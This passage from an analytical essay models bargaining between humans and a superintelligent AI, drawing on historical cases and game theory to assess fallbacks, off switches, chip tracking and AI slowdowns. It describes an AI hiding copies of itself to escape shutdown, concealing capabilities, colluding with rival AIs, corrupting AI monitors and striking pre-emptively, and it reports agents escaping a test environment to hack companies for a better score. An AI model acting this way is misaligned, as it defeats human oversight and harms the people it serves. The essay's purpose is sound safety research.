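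The leaders' statement, Euro Summit (2015), gave Greece until July 15 to raise more from value-added tax, begin pension reform and set up nearly automatic spending cuts. Greece had to transfer state assets to a fund meant to raise €50 billion, and to agree on important draft laws with its creditors before showing them to its parliament. The statement ruled out any cut in the face value of the debt and said that "the risks of not concluding swiftly the negotiations remain fully with Greece".

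Pitsoulis and Schwuchow nevertheless think that the Greek strategy was rational and won some concessions. Greece was completely unprepared for an orderly exit from the euro, so every week of deadlock raised the risk of an accidental exit that nobody wanted. Schelling called this kind of threat one that "leaves something to chance." Pitsoulis and Schwuchow credit the strategy with lower budget targets, worth about €20 billion, and with delaying the worst cuts until after an election. According to *Behind closed doors*, a study of the informal talks between leaders, the final deal also provided three years of funding, compared with five months in the offer that voters had rejected.

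Some of the new loans, however, paid for damage that the standoff had caused or worsened. The leaders demanded stronger measures because Greece's finances had deteriorated badly over the previous year, and they set aside €10 billion to €25 billion for its banks. Tsipras also failed to get the debt written down, which had been his main aim. Greece never carried out its threat to leave, but ordinary Greeks experienced something like the first two weeks of an exit, and their government gave in.

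### Villagers who kept little worth stealing

In the second half of the nineteenth century, trading caravans traveled from the coast of Angola into the interior of Africa for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) uses the reports of about 20 European travelers to study how villagers dealt with these caravans. The caravans controlled the supply of guns and could escape to the coast with whatever they stole. Most villages were undefended, and no government had authority over both sides. It often cost a strong caravan less to rob a village than to buy from it.

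The villagers protected themselves by having little to steal. They left the rubber and wax in the forest until a trader had paid for them in cloth, alcohol or tobacco, and the trader then had to wait months or even years for delivery. The villagers soon used up the payment, so the trader could not take it back. A trader who had given credit to a village also had a reason to keep its people alive and protect them from other caravans.

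Credit is necessary in Leeson's model because it makes a large trade possible without a large stock. If villagers store a surplus, the caravan robs them. If they keep only what they need and trade only on the spot, there is too little to steal or buy, and the caravan stays home. Suppose staying home is worth 60 to the caravan and the trade will be worth 80 when the villagers deliver. The caravan gives credit if it values a payoff at delivery at more than three quarters of the same payoff today.

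Villagers who refused to produce more gave up the comfort of a surplus, but they could live without it. Caravans that refused to give credit lost their profit, and going to the next village didn't help because nearly every village traded on credit. By the end of the century, producers in the remote interior were supplying exports worth close to $4 million a year through Angola alone. Some of them bargained very well. One traveler complained that villagers who already had plenty of cloth either refused to sell or asked more than his party could afford. Competition between caravans probably helped, because a caravan without rivals could have offered terms that left villagers barely better off than if they hadn't traded.

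The method did not work for everything caravans wanted. Villagers could leave rubber in the forest, but they could not do the same with cattle or people. Communities that held much of their wealth in livestock and slaves remained worth robbing, and impatient caravans robbed them. The communities recovered some of their losses by charging peaceful caravans a tribute for permission to trade. Leeson finds few mentions of credit in travelers' accounts from the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important part of the trade, and many from the second half, after the abolition of the slave trade in Angola. The lack of early mentions is weak evidence, but the pattern makes sense, because keeping no goods in store would not deter raiders who came to take people.

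### Refusing to obey a ruler

The American political scientist Gene Sharp argued in 1973 that all rulers depend on their subjects' obedience. According to Brian Martin's *Power in Nonviolence Theory* (Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace, 2010), Sharp thought that people obey out of habit, self-interest and fear of punishment, and that rulers lose their power when people stop obeying. Strikes and boycotts are among the hundreds of methods Sharp described.

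Some critics say noncooperation can work against a fairly mild opponent, such as the British in India, but not against one like the Nazis, who would kill the protesters. Martin answers that even a murderous ruler needs police, soldiers and executioners, and people to feed and arm them, and can't kill anyone if they refuse too. Attacks on peaceful protesters can also outrage more people into withdrawing their support, an effect Sharp called political jiu-jitsu.

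Martin's answer works only if the ruler needs some of the people who refuse. Ralph Summy, who studied nonviolence against ruthless opponents, observed that a ruler who needs nothing from a group can treat it as brutally as one who considers its members subhuman. Such a group has to win over people the ruler does need. The peace researcher Johan Galtung called this the great chain of nonviolence.

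The American civil rights movement is one example. Black protesters in the South faced beatings and jail and had little direct leverage over the white officials who governed them. But the violence horrified many people in the North, whose votes mattered to the national government, and that government passed civil rights laws and enforced court rulings against the Southern states. The example is mixed, because Southern businesses also needed Black workers and customers, as boycotts of buses and shops showed.

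When the ruler is human, the chain can always end with people the ruler needs. But if an AI's own machines guarded its data centers and repaired its power lines, nobody close to it could refuse on humanity's behalf. Sharp's theory therefore applies to a superintelligence only while the AI needs some people and those people are willing to act for the rest.

### Models of an AI too strong to punish

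Thompson applies similar reasoning in three models of a superintelligence that humans are too weak to punish. One adapts Leeson's account of the villagers. The other two draw on research about governments that compete for residents and about rulers with a lasting stake in what they tax.

The flight model is the one in which humans can move production to a rival AI that steals less. If the local AI takes everything, it earns S this year, but humans leave and it earns only s in every later year. If it takes a moderate amount, it earns T every year and humans stay. With a discount factor of δ, it prefers moderation if

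T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

S − T is what the AI gives up this year by holding back, and S − s is how far its income falls once humans have gone. In the running example, the AI could take all 200 points once and then get 90 a year. If a rival would leave humans 60 points, the local AI has to leave them about 60 as well and keeps 140. It will hold back if its discount factor is at least 60/110, or 0.55. A more generous rival is better for humans, but it also gives the local AI more to gain by taking everything at once. If the rival would leave humans 90 points, the local AI would need a discount factor of at least 0.82 to hold back.

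In the taxation model, humans cannot leave, but the AI still has a reason to limit what it takes, because people who lose everything have little incentive to keep producing. The condition is the same, except that T is now what the AI earns if it leaves humans just enough to keep them working. Suppose again that this takes 40 points, and that the AI would fall back to 90 without their work. The AI then keeps 160 a year and leaves them 40, provided that its discount factor is at least 40/110, or 0.36.

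Thompson writes that humans have no choices in this model, but the result depends on people producing less after the AI robs them. An AI that could force people to work just as hard for less would have no reason to leave them 40. Thompson extends the model to slavery and argues that a patient AI would feed and educate its human slaves, give them medical care, and avoid torturing them if torture reduced their output. The argument against torture depends heavily on that last condition. Human slave owners often had a lasting stake in the people they enslaved, and used violence because it made them produce more.

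In both models, humans are safer when the AI is patient. Other researchers have suggested training AIs to care only about the near future, to make them less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns against this because an impatient AI that became powerful anyway would have more reason to take everything at once.

In the credit model, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything from humans, so it has no future income from them to protect. As in Leeson's case, humans keep little worth stealing, and the AI pays in advance for goods they will produce later if

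β ≥ I/E,

where I is what it gets by ignoring humans, E is what the trade is worth to it on delivery, and β is the weight it puts on the delivery date. In the running example, ignoring humans gives the AI 90 and trade gives it 100, so β must be at least 0.9. Humans can make this easier by delivering sooner. An AI that has to wait a month discounts the goods much less than one that has to wait a year. As with reparations, patience no longer helps once the AI could get 100 on its own.

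| Model | What humans must be able to do | Discount factor the AI needs in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Move their production to a rival AI that takes less | 0.55, if the rival would leave humans 60 |
| Taxation | Produce less after the AI robs them | 0.36, if humans need 40 to keep working |
| Credit | Live on what they produce for themselves, and work for the AI only after it pays | 0.9, for delivery after one period |

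Thompson describes humans as worse off in each model than in the one before. Yet a patient AI pays the full price only in the credit model. In the other two, it always prefers moderate theft because humans tolerate it. Humans do better in the credit model because they keep nothing worth stealing.

The credit model, like Leeson's, leaves out part of the temptation for humans to cheat, which is that they would save themselves the work of producing the goods. In the model, humans get the same benefit from the advance payment whether or not they deliver, and they lose whatever the AI seizes if they don't, so delivering always looks better. But if people would rather lose what the AI could seize than do the work, they would keep the payment and deliver nothing, and an AI that foresaw this would not pay.

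Thompson concludes that humans face the worst kind of theft only if the AI is impatient and they can't punish it or leave. This is too optimistic for an AI that needs nothing from humans, since all three models assume that it wants what humans will produce in the future. Thompson does consider a self-sufficient AI that harms humans only as a side effect of its work, and suggests that humans might pay it to stop, but they would need to have something it wanted.

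### Why the villagers did better

| | Life while refusing | Could the stronger side manage without them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American embargo | Bearable for most, ruinous for some merchants | Yes, at a price Britain was willing to pay | Repeal, with no change in British policy |
| Greece | Very hard within days | Largely, by 2015 | Harsh terms, but longer funding |
| African villages | Poor but familiar | No, if it wanted rubber, wax or ivory | Payment in advance |
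| Refusal to obey | Often dangerous | Depends on who refuses | Mixed |

The villagers could live without the trade, and the caravans needed the villagers to get the goods. The Americans had only the first advantage, and Greece had very little of either. The size of the demand also mattered. Villagers asked traders to pay first, which was a small concession for a patient trader, while the Americans asked Britain to weaken its campaign against France in the middle of a war. The humans in the running example are closer to the villagers in this respect, since they only want the AI to give back 20 points that it managed without before the breach.

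The villagers also did not have to hold a coalition together. A village that stored a surplus risked being robbed, so each village had its own reason to keep little in stock, whatever the others did. The embargo, by contrast, gave individual Americans a reason to break it. Any merchant who slipped a ship out of port could sell cotton or flour abroad for much more than at home, and the temptation grew as more people obeyed the law. A human strike against the AI would probably resemble the embargo, because the AI would pay well for the first power plant to reopen.

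Finally, the villagers always kept their stocks low, so they had already carried out their threat before any caravan came to rob them and did not have to decide to punish anyone. Humans in the running example would have to choose, after a breach, to go from 80 points to 30. To copy the villagers, they would have to avoid getting used to the 80 points, or at least make the AI pay before each delivery of chips or electricity.

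These four cases were chosen for their different outcomes, so they can't show how often such threats succeed. The historical record also leaves out many successes, because when a stronger party behaves well to avoid a refusal, historians have little to record.

The cases are probably better evidence about humans than about a superintelligence. There is no obvious reason why people in a dispute with an AI would bear hardship much longer than Americans did in 1808 or Greeks did in 2015. But the stronger parties in these cases were people too, with rivals, voters or creditors of their own. They also had good reasons to want the weaker side to survive. Greece's creditors wanted it to repay its debts, and the caravans wanted to come back for more rubber.

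None of the stronger parties in these cases learned to do the weaker side's work. The caravans bought rubber from the villagers for decades without replacing them, but a superintelligence might learn to run the mines and chip factories itself while it was still paying people to run them. The villagers' method would therefore protect humans only while the AI wanted work that people had not yet done. It would not protect land, energy and machines, which the AI could take.

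## What would keep a usable exit open?

Unlike the African villagers, humans in stage 3 of the running example would live badly on their own, and the AI could get by without them. If humans left, they would have 5 points a year and the AI would have 140. People could try to raise their own exit payoff or lower the AI's. They could also make sure they can physically withdraw, or act before the AI takes over the power plants and chip factories.

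A change of 25 points in either exit payoff would have these effects on the human share in stage 3:

| | Nash's solution, with exit as the fallback | The AI makes all the offers | Outside option principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.5 | 5 | 120 |
| Human exit payoff rises from 5 to 30 | 75 | 30 | 120 |
| AI exit payoff falls from 140 to 115 | 75 | 5 | 130 |

An AI keeping to an even split of 130 each would again lose by exiting if its exit payoff were lowered to 115. The lower payoff would not help humans if the AI dictated the terms.

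### Living without the AI

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) recommends that operators of power grids and other infrastructure keep a way to run them without AI. If operators redesign a system so that it can't work without AI, any failure will be extremely hard to fix. The recommended backups include older or manual modes of operation and alternative means of communication, even though these are less efficient and cost money to maintain. The paper is about accidents and misuse, not bargaining with a superintelligence, but the same equipment and staff would serve for both.

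Electric utilities need crews who can restart a plant and operate breakers by hand. Waterworks need pumps with local controls, and food distributors need stock records that people can use when the network is down. Banks need copies of their accounts that the AI can't alter. Jackson also suggests that people who let an AI agent manage their money keep some in an account the agent can't reach, and that households prepare to manage alone for a few days.

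Ukraine had to use such a fallback in December 2015, when hackers took over the control systems of three electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do so because the substations still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. This was a mild test, though, because the outage lasted only hours, the rest of the country still worked, and nobody had redesigned the grid around a machine that people didn't understand.

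A working fallback would help humans most in the first year after exit. In the earlier breakdown of that year, they had only 3 points left, partly because they had lost 30 points' worth of skills and equipment. Without that loss, they would start at 33. At a discount factor of 0.9, exit would then be worth a steady 41 points a year instead of 30.

A fallback can disappear even if the AI never attacks it. Staff retire, spare parts run out, and managers stop paying for drills that never seem to matter. People can slow this decay by using the old methods regularly. Hospitals could do some examinations without AI every week, but if the AI were better, those patients would get worse care. A legal right to basic services without AI would also keep people in practice, because somebody would have to provide those services every day. Norway gives shoppers a similar right to pay in cash, partly so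 that they can still pay when digital systems fail.

If the AI managed the spare parts or wrote the repair manuals, it could make the fallback fail when people needed it. So drills would have to use tools and instructions that the AI doesn't control, and they should last long enough to use up the supplies people have on hand.

### How much is a fallback worth?

Suppose a fallback raises the human exit payoff in stage 3 from 5 to 30 points. Humans give up some points each year to maintain it, before they and the AI divide the output. Under Nash's solution their share rises by 12.5 points, so the fallback is worth maintaining if upkeep takes less than that each year. If the AI makes all the offers, the limit on upkeep is 25 points. Under the outside option principle, the fallback doesn't change the bargain.

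Humans would need the fallback most when the AI makes all the offers, but by then they would have only 5 points a year, too few to build it. They would have to build it earlier, while they were still well off.

A fallback is also insurance. Suppose the AI splits everything evenly, but each year there is a 2 percent chance that cooperation ends for good, for any reason. An extra 25 points in every later year is worth 250 points at a discount factor of 0.9. Two percent of that is 5 points, so humans should be willing to give up to 5 of their 130 points a year for the insurance alone. If the AI were certain to resume cooperating after one year, the insurance would be worth only half a point.

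The fallback still wouldn't make exit a credible answer to a small breach, which would leave humans with far more than 30 points.

Competition makes it hard to maintain reserves that are worth having. Suppose ten equal groups each maintain a tenth of the fallback. Each group's part raises the human exit payoff by 2.5 points and, under Nash's solution, the total human share by 1.25 points. If the groups split this gain evenly, each gets only 0.125 points, so a group will cut its reserve unless the upkeep costs it less than that or the reserve's value as insurance covers the difference.

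Jackson describes a related problem that researchers noticed after the September 11 attacks. A firm may not invest in protection if it expects to suffer anyway when a less careful firm fails. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), the research group Apollo expects economic and strategic pressure to push AI into more high-stakes settings and give it wider powers there.

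Jackson replies that resilience can be a competitive advantage. Firms and countries that adopt AI quickly may get its benefits first, but frequent accidents could set them back so far that more careful rivals overtake them. This argument is plausible for failures that happen every few years, but weaker for a break with a superintelligence, which might happen once or never. Every year before such a break, a firm that had dropped its reserve would look more efficient. Governments would probably have to pay for the reserve or require it, and test it without warning.

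### Keeping the AI dependent

Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI systems still depend on human work for labor, chips and power, as well as how capable the systems are. A regulator could ask, for example, how long a data center and its power supply would keep running if nobody came to work, which the AI's benchmark scores would not measure.

Humans could keep the AI's exit payoff down by refusing to hand over some essential jobs. In the running example, if they kept the work in the chip factories, the AI's exit payoff would stay at 110, but output would stay at 230 instead of rising to 260. Under an even split, each side would get 15 points a year less. This loss would grow as the AI became better at the work, and humans would be more tempted to hand the work over.

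Another way is to let machines do the work but have them stop unless humans keep approving it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests that robots should have to receive an authorization code at regular intervals from equipment that humans control. Each robot's hardware would check for the code, so new software could not remove the requirement. People would also keep physical switches that could quickly shut down any large power plant or grid, and two people would have to be present to restart it.

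These measures aim to use physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence can't get around. An AI can't guess a long random key, and it can't remotely close a switch that has no network connection. But it could persuade someone to close the switch. If it helped design the robots, it might leave itself a way past the check. It could also build many small generators that the rules for large plants didn't cover. Gruetzemacher hopes only to leave the AI with no route that it can be sure will work.

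Power switches also serve another of Mohseni's recommendations, preserving the ability to penalize the AI. Once the AI no longer needs human work, this ability is the only leverage humans have left. But people depend on electricity too, and a long shutdown could cut off medical equipment and food supplies. Gruetzemacher proposes that the damage needed to justify a shutdown should roughly equal the damage the shutdown would do. This resembles Thompson's condition for a credible sanction.

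A fallback can make the threat to use the switches more credible, because stored food and backup generators could make a shutdown less harmful than the breach. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that political leaders are more likely to authorize a shutdown if they know that people can get through it. An AI that knows this has more reason to avoid provoking a shutdown.

### Being able to switch it off

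People can't withdraw computing power from an AI if they don't know where it is running. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, wants governments to build an "off switch". MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research uses this term for the equipment, laws and institutions that would let humanity shut down dangerous AI systems and check that nobody was secretly building more. MIRI wants governments to use the switch to halt development of the most advanced AI for a long time, while more limited systems continue to help with problems such as disease. It argues that governments should start building the switch before they agree on a halt, since the work could take years.

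*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a more detailed draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the same institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs above 10²². The upper limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose training took about four times as many operations by the paper's figures. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence with less computing.

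To enforce these limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and inspect how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. At first, inspectors would need regular access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the checking.

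Scher and colleagues want to prevent a superintelligence rather than bargain with one, but a map of the world's AI chips would also make exit less damaging, because people could cut power to particular buildings instead of shutting down the internet. If this removed all the damage from disconnecting in the earlier example, humans would have 15 points in the first year instead of 3. At a discount factor of 0.9, exit would be worth a steady 34 points a year instead of 30.

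The off switch would lose its value if chips spread beyond the monitored buildings. MIRI thinks tracking is promising now because so few companies can make advanced chips, but would be much less promising if the supply chain expanded first. Better algorithms would also let developers build more capable systems within the same limit. An AI that foresaw a shutdown could also hide copies of itself. Gruetzemacher describes one that stores pieces of itself on many household devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts it when people become less vigilant. People would then have to search those devices, replace them or leave parts of the network off.

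Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would also mean giving up useful AI abilities and the American lead in AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They say the political will for it does not yet exist. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

### Who would hold the switch?

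Whoever can cut off the AI can also cut off the people who depend on it. Mohseni advises treating control of computing as a question of who benefits as well as safety, because whoever controls the chokepoint has leverage. A government that held the only switch could demand favors from other countries in exchange for keeping their hospitals running. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some openings for authoritarian rule, though they expect fewer than if the present race continues. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council. MIRI thinks the danger is smaller if many countries build the switch together than if one country wins the race and then imposes a halt.

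Dividing the switch among several parties reduces the danger but makes the switch less reliable. Suppose three governments each hold a key and decide independently. Each has an 80 percent chance of agreeing to a shutdown when one is needed, and a 5 percent chance of trying to misuse its key.

| Keys needed | Chance that the switch works when needed | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 14% |
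| Any two | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51% | 0.01% |

Requiring two keys looks best here, but the figures depend heavily on the key holders acting independently. Allied governments might misuse their keys together. The AI could also try to win over two of the three holders by promising them better terms than everyone else.

### Acting before dependence sets in

Mohseni recommends getting the AI to commit to future terms while people can still halt its development. The running example shows why waiting would leave humans worse off. In stage 1, Nash's solution gives humans 70 points and the AI 130, and humans can refuse to go further. Stage 3 would add 60 points. If the two sides make a binding agreement in stage 1 on how to divide these, each gets 30 and humans end up with 100.

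If humans wait until stage 2, they have 67.5 points and only 30 remain to be added, so the same rule gives them 82.5 in stage 3. Without any binding agreement, they get 62.5. Each stage of delay lowers humans' total by between 17.5 and 20 points a year. The remaining difficulty is finding a promise that a superintelligence could not later get out of.

Plans to slow AI development could give people more time to look for a usable exit. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the employees wanted governments and companies to have the option of a slowdown, though they did not ask for one yet.

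According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), some of them were worried because OpenAI had revealed that month that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies to get a better score on a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) posted a letter in which the legislators who led work on three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately agree on a common pace.

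Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law that would require companies near the frontier to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators with the same access as employees. Companies would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help improve the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan (Parekh, 2026). The government could also block training or release if safety had not kept up with capability.

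Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, during which it may use a new model for safety and security work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

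Suppose an AI that could manage without people is ten model generations away. If every such wait delayed the next generation by its full length, 90-day waits would add about two and a half years in total, and 14-day waits would add less than five months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Three years would be enough to train power plant crews or agree on inspections, but not if people used the time to hand over more plants to AI.

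The plan also regulates AI companies, but dependence grows mostly among their customers. An electricity company could keep replacing its operators with AI during every wait. A rule aimed at dependence might let the company hand work over to AI only after it had run its plant for a month without AI, and require it to repeat the test every year.

Both the wait and the power to block training depend on how capable a model appears. Mohseni warns against making a halt depend only on capability, since that gives every capable AI a reason to hide what it can do. Amodei's embedded evaluators would make hiding riskier. Tests of dependence, such as running a power plant without the AI, would also help, because an AI would find it harder to fake their results than to do badly on a capability test.

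Critics object to Amodei's plan for different reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports keeping state laws and legal liability alongside any federal law, but considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. He objects that the company races toward superintelligence to set a good example, and so draws others into the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition worsens the risks, but doubts that the industry should police itself when Amodei's own company is winning.

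### Keeping another AI to move to

In Thompson's flight model, having a rival AI protected humans because they could take their work to it. To keep that option, people would have to store their records and build their machines in forms that more than one AI could use. They would also need enough rival AIs with separate owners, chips and goals. This arrangement might be less efficient than having one system run everything.

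The rivals could agree not to compete. Suppose that several AIs in stage 3 each have an exit payoff of 140 and that humans can work with only one at a time. If the AIs compete, they bid the human share up to 120. If they collude, they give humans just over 5 and divide the other 115 points among themselves. An AI that secretly offered humans slightly more could take nearly all of the 115 for one year, but the others would then compete and nobody would gain anything afterward. With n AIs, collusion holds if

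115/[n(1 − δ)] ≥ 115, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To collude, two AIs would need a discount factor of only 0.5, and ten would need 0.9. A superintelligence might well be that patient. Collusion would be even easier if the AIs could detect a secret offer within a day instead of a year.

Humans could make cheating more attractive by offering the winner a long contract. At a discount factor of 0.9, two colluding AIs each expect 575 points over all future years. One that cheated to win a seven-year contract would get about 600. But humans would then have promised not to leave for seven years, with little protection if the winner broke the contract.

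Generous rivals may also become rarer over time. Mohseni models a population of AIs in which those that keep more resources spread faster. An AI that leaves humans a share x grows more slowly than one that leaves them nothing, unless monitors catch and punish the greedy one. If monitors catch greedy AIs with probability q and take away a fraction σ of their resources, generous AIs survive only if σq is at least x. If generous AIs leave humans half and the penalty is 80 percent, monitors would have to catch at least 62.5 percent of greedy AIs.

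If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, they become less reliable as greedy AIs spread. Suppose they catch 90 percent of greedy AIs when these are very rare. Once greedy AIs make up about 31 percent of the population, the monitors catch too few to stop them from taking over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. Humans would qualify, but they might not understand what they were monitoring.

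### Would preparing to leave provoke the AI?

An AI might treat preparations for exit as a sign that humans were about to leave, and act first. Suppose that humans in stage 3 need a year to build the fallback that raises their exit payoff from 5 to 30. At a discount factor of 0.9, leaving is worth 50 points to them now. Next year it will be worth 300, or 270 in today's terms, so power shifts toward them by 220. The two sides gain 1,150 by continuing to cooperate. Because this gain is larger than the shift, Powell's condition for a breakdown in bargaining is not met, and the AI has no reason to end cooperation merely to prevent the shift.

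The AI does have a reason to obstruct the fallback in ways that sacrifice less of its own payoff. Under Nash's solution, a finished fallback would lower that payoff by 12.5 points a year. The AI could give up as much as that to lobby against the project, or to make the AI-run service so cheap that the reserve looked wasteful.

An AI that could use force is more dangerous. If it could seize 235 of the 260 points a year, and a finished fallback would put 30 points permanently out of its reach, the two sides would gain only 200 by staying at peace, less than the shift of 220. The AI would then do better to strike before the fallback was ready. Humans can reduce this risk by building the fallback before any AI is strong enough to win such a fight, or by building it slowly enough that little changes in any one year.

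The kind of preparation also matters. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become better able to withstand conflict involving advanced AI, without trying to slow its development. The strategy is designed for rivalry between countries and draws on measures that made the Cold War nuclear standoff more stable. Stored food and hand-operated pumps also protect people from storms and hackers, so an AI could learn little from them about whether humans planned to stop cooperating. A switch that cuts off the AI's power is more clearly aimed at the AI, and even an AI that intended to keep the bargain would have reason to fear that someone might use the switch by mistake.
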